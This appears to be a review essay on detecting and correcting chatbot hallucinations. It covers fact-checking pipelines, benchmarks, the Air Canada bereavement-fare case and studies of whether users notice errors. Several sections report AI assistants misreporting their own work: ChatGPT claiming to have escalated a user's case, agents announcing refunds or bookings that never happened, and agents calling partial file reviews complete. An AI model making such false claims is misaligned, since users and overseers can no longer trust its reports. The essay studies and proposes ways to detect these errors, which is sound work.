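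One such case is a reply that gives the capacity of the Stade de France as 80,000. Wikipedia gives 80,698, so the annotators marked the claim as refuted. Qwen3-32B, a larger version of Qwen3-8B, also labeled it refuted when it reasoned without examples, but classed 80,000 as a reasonable approximation when given examples. Most people would also accept the rounded figure in conversation. An editor that followed the annotators would make the reply more exact but probably less natural.

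The splitting step can also produce items that aren't claims. In one example, it split a list of regional television channels into items such as "BBC One Wales". Overall, the splits were good, with an average rating of 0.883 out of 1 on a sample of 100.

A more serious problem for conversation is that, under the instructions in *FineDialFact*, a claim counts as supported if either the source or the transcript backs it. A claim should also be rejected if either one contradicts it, but the instructions don't cover a claim that one backs and the other contradicts. Fine-Refine also uses the transcript as evidence, so an earlier false claim, such as the 1910 date, could count as support for a later one.

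Training can improve a small checker. After Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels and reasoning from GPT-4o, it labelled 81.4% of the HybriDialogue claims correctly, about the same as GPT-4o. But training can also introduce new errors even when the average score rises. In *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) trained six checkers and tested each on three sets of dialogue claims. F1 rose in all 18 comparisons, but in each one, between 3.1% and 12.5% of the analysed cases went from right to wrong. In one such case, "it" referred to a diet under discussion, while the evidence repeated the phrase "Paleolithic diet". The checker correctly rejected the claim before training but accepted it afterwards.

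### The checker and the scorer

In Fine-Refine, the small model checks its own drafts. The paper that introduced the fact score used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compute it. Fine-Refine appears to use the same scorer, because it repeats that paper's results for G-Retriever to the second decimal place. The checker and the scorer are therefore different models. They also search differently, but both use the same three labels and rely on Wikipedia.

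The small model and the scorer may therefore make some of the same mistakes. Gupta and colleagues found that checkers often accept a false claim when it shares many words with the evidence. In one example, a reply says that the biathlon combines two sports in an event called the cross-country ski race. Several checkers accepted it, although the evidence gives the two sports as cross-country skiing and rifle shooting. If both the small model and the scorer accept false claims because of this kind of overlap, Fine-Refine can raise the fact score by copying words from Wikipedia without making the reply true.

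When the researchers introduced the fact score, they compared it with human labels for 100 claims from each dataset and found 78% agreement on both. Nobody made the same comparison for replies that Fine-Refine had revised. That comparison matters because automatic checks can fail, as FaithDial's critic did when it missed most of the hallucinations that people found. Fine-Refine's improvement is probably real, since random scoring errors would tend to shrink a difference rather than create one. The size of the improvement is less certain, and having people label a sample of revised replies would remove much of the doubt.

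### A corrected word and a lower score

One conversation in *Fine-Refine* is about the decans, 36 groups of stars in ancient Egyptian astronomy. After a reply explaining what they are, the user asks, "How many signs are there?" Qwen3-8B drafts, "There are 36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars." The checker rejects the claim that there are 36 signs but accepts that each represents a group of stars. The revised reply is "There are 36 decans, each representing a group of stars."

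The fact score rises from 0.5 to 1, but the ratings fall for fitting the context (from 2.99 to 2.04) and for naturalness (from 2.56 to 2.02). Chen and colleagues see this as a conflict between accuracy and the quality of conversation.

The judge model's rating seems too harsh, since the new reply is clear and gives the number the user wanted. For comparison, human raters in *USR* gave a small model an average of 2.13 for fitting the context, and that model's replies were understandable only 60% of the time. Gemma may have rated the draft higher because the draft repeated the user's word "signs". Across many replies, Gemma's context ratings correlate with human ratings at about 0.5, only slightly below the correlation between two people's ratings. That is good enough for comparing averages, but a single rating is weak evidence about the quality of one reply.

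The reply is still flawed because it replaces the user's word without explaining why, so the user may wonder whether signs and decans are the same thing. In later astrology they are not, because each of the 12 zodiac signs contains three decans. A better reply would be "There are 36, but they're called decans, not signs," which is accurate and also makes the correction clear. Fine-Refine checks whether each claim is true, but it has no step for checking whether the reply deals with a mistaken word in the user's question.

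### The wait for a reply

On average, Chen and colleagues found 8.22 atomic claims in a reply. Each round needs one call to the model to split the reply, one to check each claim and one to rewrite. If the number of claims stays the same, the total for three rounds, including the draft, is

1 + 3 × (1 + 8.22 + 1) ≈ 32 calls

The system also makes about 25 searches. An ordinary reply takes one call, and three rounds of the original Self-Refine take seven.

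The delay needn't be 32 times as long, because the system can check all the claims in a round at once. The draft and three rounds of splitting, checking and rewriting then take ten steps in sequence. The researchers report no response times, but if each step took two seconds, the user would wait 20 seconds, compared with about a minute if the calls ran one after another. Chatbots usually show their words as they generate them, but with this method the user sees nothing until the last rewrite is finished.

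Stopping after one round would take about 11 calls and four steps, or eight seconds on the same assumption. For Qwen3 on HybriDialogue, that would keep about 80% of the gain in the fact score and lose less naturalness. A system could also check only replies that contain names, dates or numbers, or run a second round only if the first found a refuted claim. Or it could show the draft immediately and check it in the background, but the user might ask the next question before a correction arrived.

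## Assistants that misreport what they have done

In May 2025 Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had spent nearly a month encouraging his delusion that the fate of the world depended on him. He told it that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that OpenAI would take the case seriously. When Brooks, who was sceptical, asked whether this was true, ChatGPT said that his distressed language had automatically set off an internal alert and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked about the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that several critical flags had been submitted and that the conversation was due for human review.

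With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether the company's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. ChatGPT's claim about a manual alert was therefore false. Its claim about an automatic alert may have been true but was unsupported, because ChatGPT had no way to know.

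### The system's own record as the source

An assistant's claim about its own actions, such as ChatGPT saying that it alerted OpenAI, can't be looked up in an encyclopedia and has to be checked against a record of what the system did and a list of what it can do. A language model acts by calling tools, which are functions such as a web search or a hotel booking, and the software around the model normally logs each call and its result. A model can report an action that isn't in the log, report success when the evidence shows failure, or describe a tool as having an ability it lacks. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, has a separate label for each of these errors.

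A complete log can settle more claims than an encyclopedia can. If the log contains no booking, the assistant didn't make one, whereas a fact missing from Wikipedia may still be true. But a log covers only what it was built to record. A list of ChatGPT's own tool calls would refute the claim about the manual alert but couldn't settle the one about the automatic alert.

Even a logged call doesn't prove that the action worked. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline assistant that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which the final state of the database or device showed whether the assistant had done its job. The assistant failed in 1,730 of them and said it had succeeded in 616 of those failures, about 6% of all the conversations.

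Judge models that read the conversations were poor at spotting these cases. Their best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. False announcements made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecoms tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the gap.

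A model can misreport its own work even when the log of that work is part of its input. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 80% of those runs, the final report either described the review as complete or didn't mention the unread files. The prompts didn't pressure the models to lie, and every file fitted within the amount of text they could process. The study examined reports on long tasks, not replies in a conversation.

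Claims about abilities depend on a different source, a description of what the assistant can do, and the model often doesn't have one. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, told eight models that they were assistants at places such as a water park, a bar or a library, without saying what they could do there. The models had no means of acting in the world. In one bar scenario, two customers argued in front of the assistant after one had hit the other with a bottle. Seven of the eight models claimed in at least 98% of sessions that they were taking, or could take, some real-world action, such as calling the police. The eighth, GPT-5.6, did so in 61%. When only the injured customer described the incident, five of the eight models made such claims in 1% of sessions or fewer.

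Lee blames operators who assign a protective role without stating its limits. This is plausible, since a model told only that it is the bar's assistant could reasonably infer that it has some way to reach the staff. But Lee varied the setting and the form of the conversation, not whether the instructions stated limits, so the experiments don't test whether stating them would help. Adler recommends the same remedy for ChatGPT, in the form of an up-to-date list of its features. The list would also help prevent offers that the assistant can't fulfil. For example, *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors, includes replies that report a tool's result correctly and then offer to do something for which no tool exists.

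### A viewing booked too early

Some false claims about actions are visible in the conversation itself, because the assistant announces a result before it has the information it would need. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues built a benchmark for errors of this kind, which they describe in *DIALFORK* (2026). They model the task an assistant is meant to carry out as

W = (S, A, δ, O)

S is the set of states the conversation can be in, such as waiting for the user's name. A is the set of actions the assistant can take, such as asking which apartment the user wants to see. O is the goal, here a booked viewing. The transition function δ determines the next state from the current state and what the user has just said. For example, once the user has given a name, the next state is the one in which the assistant asks about the apartment.

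Burdisso and colleagues call any departure from this model a procedural hallucination and distinguish four types. In their simplified example, a user called Mark has asked to book a viewing and given his name. The assistant should now ask which apartment he means.

| What goes wrong | The assistant's next turn | Does it make a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the workflow of another task | It starts a search for apartments and asks about his budget | No |
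| It takes steps in the wrong order, or skips or repeats them | It announces that the viewing is booked | Yes |
| It pursues another goal | It suggests co-living instead | No |
| It follows an extra rule that conflicts with the goal | It asks him to confirm that his name is Mark | No |

Most of these examples are failures to do the job, and calling them hallucinations uses the word too broadly. Asking Mark to confirm his name, for example, makes no unsupported claim. But the announcement is a hallucination in the ordinary sense, because it claims an action that cannot have happened. The assistant doesn't know which apartment to book or when, and Mark notices immediately and asks, "Which one?"

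To build the benchmark, Burdisso and colleagues had one language model, Gemma 4, play both the user and the assistant in 24 kinds of task, producing 2,134 conversations that followed the correct workflow. They then reran each conversation with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that the opening matched the original except for occasional small changes in wording. At a chosen turn, they inserted a hidden instruction telling the assistant to make a particular type of error, then let the conversation continue. With four types of error and four starting points, each correct conversation produced 16 faulty ones. HalluHard's three-turn test did not pair correct and faulty conversations in this way.

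The full conversations are less clear-cut than the simplified example. In one, the assistant takes Mark's name, immediately asks whether he has a message for the letting agency, and then offers to book. Mark supplies the apartment, day and time himself, and the assistant says the booking is done. The order is wrong, but by then the assistant has the details it should have asked for. Still, when 30 people judged a sample of the conversations, they placed the start of the error within one assistant turn of the true position in 77% of cases.

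Burdisso and colleagues then tested how well programs could find the turn where a conversation first went wrong. Their own detectors group sentences by function, so that all the ways of asking for a name count as one step. From 1,061 correct conversations, the detectors learn how likely each step is after the two before it:

pₜ = P(nₜ | nₜ₋₂, nₜ₋₁)

where nₜ is the step at turn t. One version raises an alarm at the first turn where pₜ falls below a threshold, and another where the probability drops sharply from one turn to the next. An announcement that a viewing is booked rarely follows a question about someone's name, so it gets a low probability. The researchers compared these detectors with five open language models that read the whole conversation, with or without a description of the correct workflow.

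| Method | Average distance from the true turn | Faulty conversations flagged | Correct conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors based on the order of steps | 1.9 to 2.2 turns | 93–95% | 12–16% |
| Language models without the workflow | 4.5 to 6.5 turns | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| Language models with the workflow | 1.8 to 2.6 turns | 93–97% | 17–82% |

The language models mainly lacked a description of what should have happened. When given one, most of them found the turn about as well as the detectors did. The detectors also had the advantage of training on conversations that the same simulator had produced for the same tasks.

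The detectors' false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 conversations are faulty. A detector that flags 94% of faulty conversations and 12% of correct ones would catch about nine of the ten and raise 119 false alarms. A person could review that many, but a system that automatically tried to repair every flagged conversation would mostly interfere with correct ones.

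These detectors also use only the text. If an assistant asks Mark every question in the right order and then announces a booking it never made, the conversation reads exactly like one in which the booking was made. Only a check of the booking system can reveal the error, as in Advani's airline example.

### The first false turn and its consequences

A checker with the tool record can trace a false statement to its origin. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks for a flight from London to Paris on 20 May. The assistant calls the search tool with Berlin as the destination, and the tool returns flight BA8472 at $280. The assistant then tells the user it has found a flight from London to Paris for $280.

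The false sentence is in the final reply, but the error began with the tool call, which the user never saw. An editor who saw only the reply and the search result might change "Paris" to "Berlin", which would make the sentence true but leave the user without a flight to Paris.

In the paper's benchmark, HaluCheck, a model must say whether a conversation contains an error, quote the false segment word for word, and identify the earliest turn where an error occurs. It must also mark later errors that follow from this one as consequences and propose a correction for each error. In the flight example, the earliest error is "Berlin" in the tool call, which should be "Paris". The reply's "from London to Paris" is a consequence, and the correction is to explain that the search returned a Berlin flight and to call the tool again.

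Qiu and colleagues made the test conversations by inserting one error into a real record of an assistant using tools, then adjusting the later turns to follow from it. The error could be in the plan, in the tool call or in the reading of the result, as when a database returns 5 and the assistant reports 8. The researchers scored the quoting and the corrections only on a separate part of the benchmark, which consists of factual texts with errors inserted. These are the English results, in percent, for four of the 14 models.

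| Step | Material | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is an error | Factual texts | 84.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 54.8 |
| Quote the false segments (F1) | Factual texts | 73.0 | 42.9 | 47.0 | 23.7 |
| Correct the segments it found | Factual texts | 86.0 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 21.1 |
| Say whether there is an error | Conversations with tools | 72.3 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 52.8 |
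| Find the earliest false turn | Conversations with tools | 76.2 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 54.3 |

Half of the examples contain an error, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on saying whether there is one. GPT-5.4 did this about equally well on both kinds of material, but it was much worse at quoting exactly what was false. The last row covers only faulty conversations that the model had already flagged. On average, the 14 models flagged between 76% and 86% of the faulty conversations, depending on how obvious the error was, so a system that had to take both steps would find the starting point less often than the last row suggests. Errors in planning were the hardest to detect.

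On the Chinese conversations with tools, the best model scored only 64.6% at detecting whether there was an error, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which probably flagged almost every conversation, scored exactly 50%. Flaws in the test conversations may explain some of the difficulty. People who checked a sample found that only 84% of the errors inserted into the Chinese conversations were valid, compared with 92% in English.

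Results on the benchmark are also an uncertain guide to how well models find errors that arise naturally. Models that found more of the inserted errors tended to find more of the real ones in another collection, AgentHallu, but overall accuracy on the two collections was barely correlated (0.17).

The largest gap is that Qiu and colleagues give no score for marking later errors as consequences of earlier ones, or for correcting a conversation that involves tools. A repair depends on both. A checker that finds "Berlin" but misses the false sentence in the reply would leave the user believing that the $280 flight goes to Paris.

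### Checking each turn as it arrives

A system that checks every reply before sending it can stop the first false one, so it has less need to search earlier turns for the source of an error. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also checks conversations turn by turn, but to measure errors rather than block them. Its assistants talk to a simulated user who is upset, for example after losing a job. An assistant can call 31 tools, including maps, weather reports and news searches, to fit its suggestions to the user's situation. Like most people in ordinary use, the user sees only the replies, not the tool record.

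After each reply, a language model lists the concrete facts in it, such as a named café or the current weather. A fact counts as supported only if the user stated it earlier or a tool returned it. General encouragement and suggestions like keeping a journal need no support. The assistant's own earlier statements do not count as evidence, unlike in FineDialFact.

A user can still reintroduce a mistake by repeating it. Read literally, the rule would accept the 1910 date once the visitor had written "1910!"

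Without tools, many assistants invented details of the user's surroundings. Of the Gemini 2.5 Flash replies that contained any facts, 65% included unsupported ones, and access to tools reduced this to 21%. The rate fell for all nine models, although for Qwen3-Next it fell only from 62% to 58%. Human reviewers of a sample of 150 replies agreed with 89% of those the checker had flagged, so the large reductions are probably real. These are older and mostly small models, and newer ones may invent less.

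The checker's instructions focus on places, events and conditions, but the same rule would have caught ChatGPT's promises to Brooks, because neither his messages nor any tool result showed that anyone had escalated his case.

TEA-Bench's instructions to the assistant are less of a model for honest reporting. They tell it to talk like a supportive person who quietly looks things up, and never to mention its tools or imply that it is an AI. The assistant therefore cannot say "I checked the map", and the user cannot tell whether it looked up a café or made one up. After an unsupported claim, the simulated user receives a note identifying the doubtful detail and expresses scepticism about it, but real users get no such note. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports real chats in which models claimed to have run code, opened links and set reminders.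 Users challenged some of these claims and let others pass without comment.

### Repairing the sentence, the later turns and the action

Correcting a wrong date means replacing it and perhaps fixing whatever the system has since based on it. If the false claim is about an action, the system's statement and the later turns that depend on it have to be corrected, and the action itself has to be dealt with too.

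ChatGPT's first reply to Brooks should have said that it could not contact OpenAI and told him how he could. Once it had promised to escalate the case, it would have had to withdraw that promise, along with the claimed manual alert and the later status report that depended on it. Even then, nobody at OpenAI would have received a report. Brooks eventually wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. After an automated exchange, the team sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

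In the flight example, the assistant can use its tool to search again with the right destination. The flight number and price in its reply belong to the Berlin flight, so it has to replace those as well as the sentence about the route. If the user has already answered "Great, book it", the assistant may have bought a ticket to Berlin. If so, it also has to cancel the ticket, find out whether the airline charges for that, and tell the user what happened.

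A false claim to have taken an action seems easier to repair, because the assistant can take the action now. If it has told Mark that his viewing is booked, it could ask which apartment he wants and make the booking. But it should also say that the earlier confirmation was wrong, since Mark may already have arranged his day around it, and the time he wants may no longer be free.

Before it acts, the assistant has to check the booking system as well as the conversation. If a detector has raised a false alarm, the booking already exists, and a repair that skips this check would make a second one. The same mistake with a refund would pay the customer twice.

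Some actions cannot be undone. An assistant that has emailed the wrong person can write again to explain, but it cannot take back the first message. For such actions, the check has to come before the tool call. In the flight example, comparing the destination in the call with the one the user gave would have been enough.

Operators can prevent some of the false announcements without a language model. If the booking software writes the confirmation, with a reference number from the database, the confirmation appears only when the booking exists. The model can still falsely claim that it has booked a viewing, but Mark can see that no confirmation has arrived.

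## The Air Canada chatbot and readers who do not notice errors

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied, incorrectly, that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the website, and according to that page Air Canada did not accept requests once the travel was complete.

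These facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which rules on small claims. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have picked a reply that an employee had written in advance. If so, no language model hallucinated. This makes no difference to the customer, because the claim was unsupported and the reply looked official either way.

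### Two tickets and a refused refund

Moffatt booked the outbound flight that day for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, booked the flight home for $845.38. On the first day, an Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about applying after the trip. Moffatt sent in the first application on 17 November, the day before flying home, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter.

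In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and took the claim to the tribunal.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because it didn't supply the text.

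Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline's best argument was that relying on the chatbot was unreasonable, since it had linked to the page with the correct answer. But Air Canada never explained why that page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no rule for deciding which of the airline's two conflicting statements took precedence.

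Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision did not come from a court, as *Business Law Today* points out, so judges don't have to follow it.

Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference between the price of the tickets and what they would have cost at the bereavement fare, in effect granting the discount that the chatbot had wrongly said was available. The damages came to $650.88, and with interest and fees Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The decision contains two addition errors. This table recalculates the totals from the fares, taxes and charges listed in the decision.

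| | Outbound | Return | Correct total | Total in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
| Price at the bereavement fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 | $650.88 |

Each slip cost Moffatt $10. Moffatt had calculated the claim from the correct ticket total, and Rivers replaced the resulting figure with one that was $10 too low. The wrong totals then carried through to the damages. This is a small case of error propagation in a document written by a person, and it is easy to miss because the reasoning around the figures is clear and nothing prompts the reader to add them up.

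### Correcting a message after someone has acted on it

Updating the chatbot would help the next customer, but it would do nothing for Moffatt, who had already bought the tickets.

If Air Canada had quietly changed the chatbot's reply in the stored conversation to match its policy, Moffatt would still have lost money, and anyone who opened the conversation later would have seen correct advice that Moffatt appeared to have ignored. The screenshot would have been the only remaining evidence of the original reply. A silent edit can leave a user worse off than no edit. An operator may still want the model to read a corrected transcript so that it doesn't repeat the error, but the user should be able to see the original message and a note of what changed.

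A prompt correction could have prevented part of the loss, since about half of it came from the return flight, which Moffatt booked five days after the chat. A message within those five days might have said: "On 11 November our chatbot told you that you could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. That was wrong. We can't accept requests once your trip is over. If you have booked because of this, please call us before you fly."

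A message that only stated the correct policy would have been much less useful, because Moffatt would have had to notice that it contradicted the earlier reply and then work out that the plan to claim the money back would not work. The correction has to identify the old statement because the customer's plans depend on it.

### Whether users would notice

Moffatt found out about the error only when Air Canada's employees explained the policy. Most users are in a similar position, because they ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Still, one might expect them to doubt an answer that is strange enough.

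Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people, who believed they were helping to try out a new health assistant. Each person chose one prompt from a set of samples, sent it, and received false information in return. The researchers varied whether the assistant's manner was more or less conversational. They also varied the means of checking the answer:

| Version | What the user saw |
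|---|---|
| No verification | Only the reply |
| Cue | A small icon warning that the information might be incorrect |
| Forced check | A button the user had to click in order to continue |
| Optional check | A button the user could click or ignore |

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. This was true even of absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an article from Penn State, where Sundar works. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people normally think of machines as mechanical and unable to make subjective judgements or detect emotions, but are less likely to think this way when the machine is conversational.

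Nearly half of those who had the option checked the information. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the icon alone did not lower it. Some of the people who chose to click may already have been doubtful, so comparing them with those who didn't click exaggerates the optional button's effect. The forced check is fairer evidence because everyone in that group had to click, but McVerry doesn't report its result separately and gives no effect sizes. Combining the two manners with the four kinds of check also leaves only about 60 people in each of the eight groups.

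The participants chatted for only one exchange, using a question someone else had written. They could not ask a follow-up question and catch the assistant in a contradiction. They also had less reason to care about the answer than a patient would.

The buttons work somewhat like a visible correction, because the message stays in place and the user learns separately whether evidence supports it. The icon only indicates that something may be wrong. If that difference explains the result, operators should name the false claim in a correction instead of reminding users that chatbots make mistakes. But customers have to suspect an error before they click an optional button, and an operator can send a correction to those who don't.

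Other studies of warnings have had mixed results. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine GPT-3.5 answers and of versions with minor or major hallucinations. Those who had read a warning about hallucinations were better at detecting them. But Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found in *AI talking science* that a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how credible 508 people found its information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The tasks may explain the difference. People asked to rate a text's accuracy are already looking for errors, and a warning about false statements helps them know what to look for. Someone booking a flight after a death in the family is not checking the chatbot's answers for errors.

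Readers can miss a chatbot's errors even when they are able to look up the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people web search and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Many relied on the chatbot anyway. Whether people checked depended largely on the person, and some always checked while others never did. People were more likely to agree with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm manner. Those who also consulted other AI tools were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

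A company can't count on complaints to reveal these errors. Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Can you imagine?*, found that customers were more satisfied with a service chatbot that seemed human, and that hallucinations lowered their satisfaction less when it did. They recommend that companies use human-like chatbots. That may raise satisfaction scores, but the chatbot could give just as many false answers while fewer customers report them.

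### Apologies that correct nothing

Some users do notice a chatbot's errors. Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), examines 24 real conversations in which people recognised an error and pursued it over several turns. Some told the chatbot what they knew to be true. Others tested it with questions they could already answer, asked whether it had hallucinated, or complained. Erdal specifically searched for such conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how often users catch errors.

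The title comes from a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT gave one wrong link after another, apologising each time. When the user complained, it apologised again and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked". ChatGPT had not checked anything, so it was falsely reporting an action, as it had in its promises to Brooks, and the user still had no working link.

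Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The user's complaint treats the chatbot as someone who can explain what went wrong, and the model generates text that fits the complaint, but it has no memory of why it produced the earlier link. An operator can avoid this by leaving the explanation out of a correction unless a log supports it. The user needs to know which link was wrong and where the right page is, or that the chatbot can't find it.

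Nor can users treat an apology as proof that they were right to object, since models also give up correct answers under pressure.

### Checking the conversations of a legal chatbot

If customers miss errors, the operator has to look for them. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) presents a hallucination detector for chatbots that advise Indian consumers on complaints against banks, phone companies and other businesses. The chatbots run on Llama 3.1 8B and retrieve passages from legal documents before they answer. A wrong answer can send someone to the wrong office or make them miss a step in a claim.

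For each reply, the detector retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot did and summarises the earlier conversation. A language model lists the statements that the passages and the summary don't support. It then scores each statement for severity from 1 to 5 and drops those below 4.

In one conversation, a user asks whether the state of Tripura has any consumer courts. The chatbot places the state commission in Agartala, gives two phone numbers and offers further help. None of this is in the retrieved passages. The detector scores the location 4, because a user could try to contact a body that doesn't exist, and the phone numbers 5. The offer of help scores 1 and is filtered out. The severity score reflects what could happen if the user acted on a statement that proved false, which seems a sensible way to handle small talk. By this standard, the filter would surely have kept the 90-day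 claim in Moffatt's case.

To test HalluDetect, legal experts held 115 conversations with the basic chatbot, which averaged about seven turns and four hallucinations each. Human reviewers then judged what HalluDetect and two older detectors had flagged, and noted any hallucinations the detectors had missed.

| Detector | Flags that were correct | Hallucinations found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
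| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |

The older detectors check one turn at a time and often flag polite remarks and questions. HalluDetect makes far fewer such mistakes, but nearly half of its flags are still wrong. In one case, it flagged an email address in a draft legal notice because the address wasn't in the legal documents, even though the user had supplied it earlier in the conversation.

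Anaokar and colleagues then compared five chatbot designs. Their main measure is

HPT = number of hallucinations flagged ÷ number of chatbot turns

A language model played the customer, guided by summaries of 30 of the experts' conversations. The basic design rewrites the user's question to make sense without the transcript, retrieves passages and then answers. A second design adds an instruction to answer only from those passages. EditorBot drafts a reply and revises it. FactChecker splits the draft into claims and checks each one, much as Fine-Refine does. AgentBot divides the work among roles modelled on a law office. A "receptionist" directs the question, a "paralegal" finds documents, a "lawyer" answers and a "drafter" writes any formal letters.

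| Design | Model calls per reply | Hallucinations per turn | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | 0.82 | 60.0% |
| With a stricter instruction | 2 | 0.77 | 63.3% |
| EditorBot | 3 | 0.45 | 56.7% |
| FactChecker | 4 | 0.59 | 50.0% |
| AgentBot | 3 | 0.42 | 46.7% |

AgentBot roughly halved the number of hallucinations per turn. The percentages in the last column are weaker evidence. They are consistent with samples of 30 conversations per design, which would mean 14 affected conversations for AgentBot and 18 for the basic chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the model to keep to its sources had little or no benefit. When the researchers averaged the rate within each conversation first, the design with this stricter instruction did worse than the basic one, at 0.89 against 0.79.

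The detector produced these counts, so they include its false alarms. If it was as accurate on AgentBot's replies as on the basic chatbot's, the true rate would be about one hallucination in every four turns, which is still high for legal advice.

AgentBot's errors also seem to cluster. At 0.42 errors per turn, randomly scattered errors would appear in about 88% of five-turn conversations, but the detector flagged fewer than half of AgentBot's conversations. One false claim may lead to others, or AgentBot may lack good documents on a few topics. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

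HalluDetect misses some serious errors. In one reply, the chatbot told a user to file a complaint at an Air India office in Bangalore and gave a street address that included the floor and postcode. The address was wrong and appeared nowhere in the legal documents, but HalluDetect did not flag it. Anaokar and colleagues attribute this to the reply's fluency and to the detector sometimes relying on what its model learned in training. The human reviewers may have missed similar errors, which would mean the detector finds a smaller share of hallucinations than the table suggests.

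The detector is also slow. Anaokar and colleagues estimate that it takes 1,388 seconds, or about 23 minutes, per conversation. The true figure is probably much lower, because their estimate assumes that a model processes input as slowly as it generates output. They recommend the detector mainly for auditing conversations afterwards, when the customer may already have left the website.

An overnight audit would have come too late for Moffatt's first ticket purchase but four days before the second. The airline still could not safely have sent corrections automatically, because nearly half of the detector's flags were wrong and it would have told many customers to disregard good advice. An employee would first have had to compare the flagged reply with the bereavement page.
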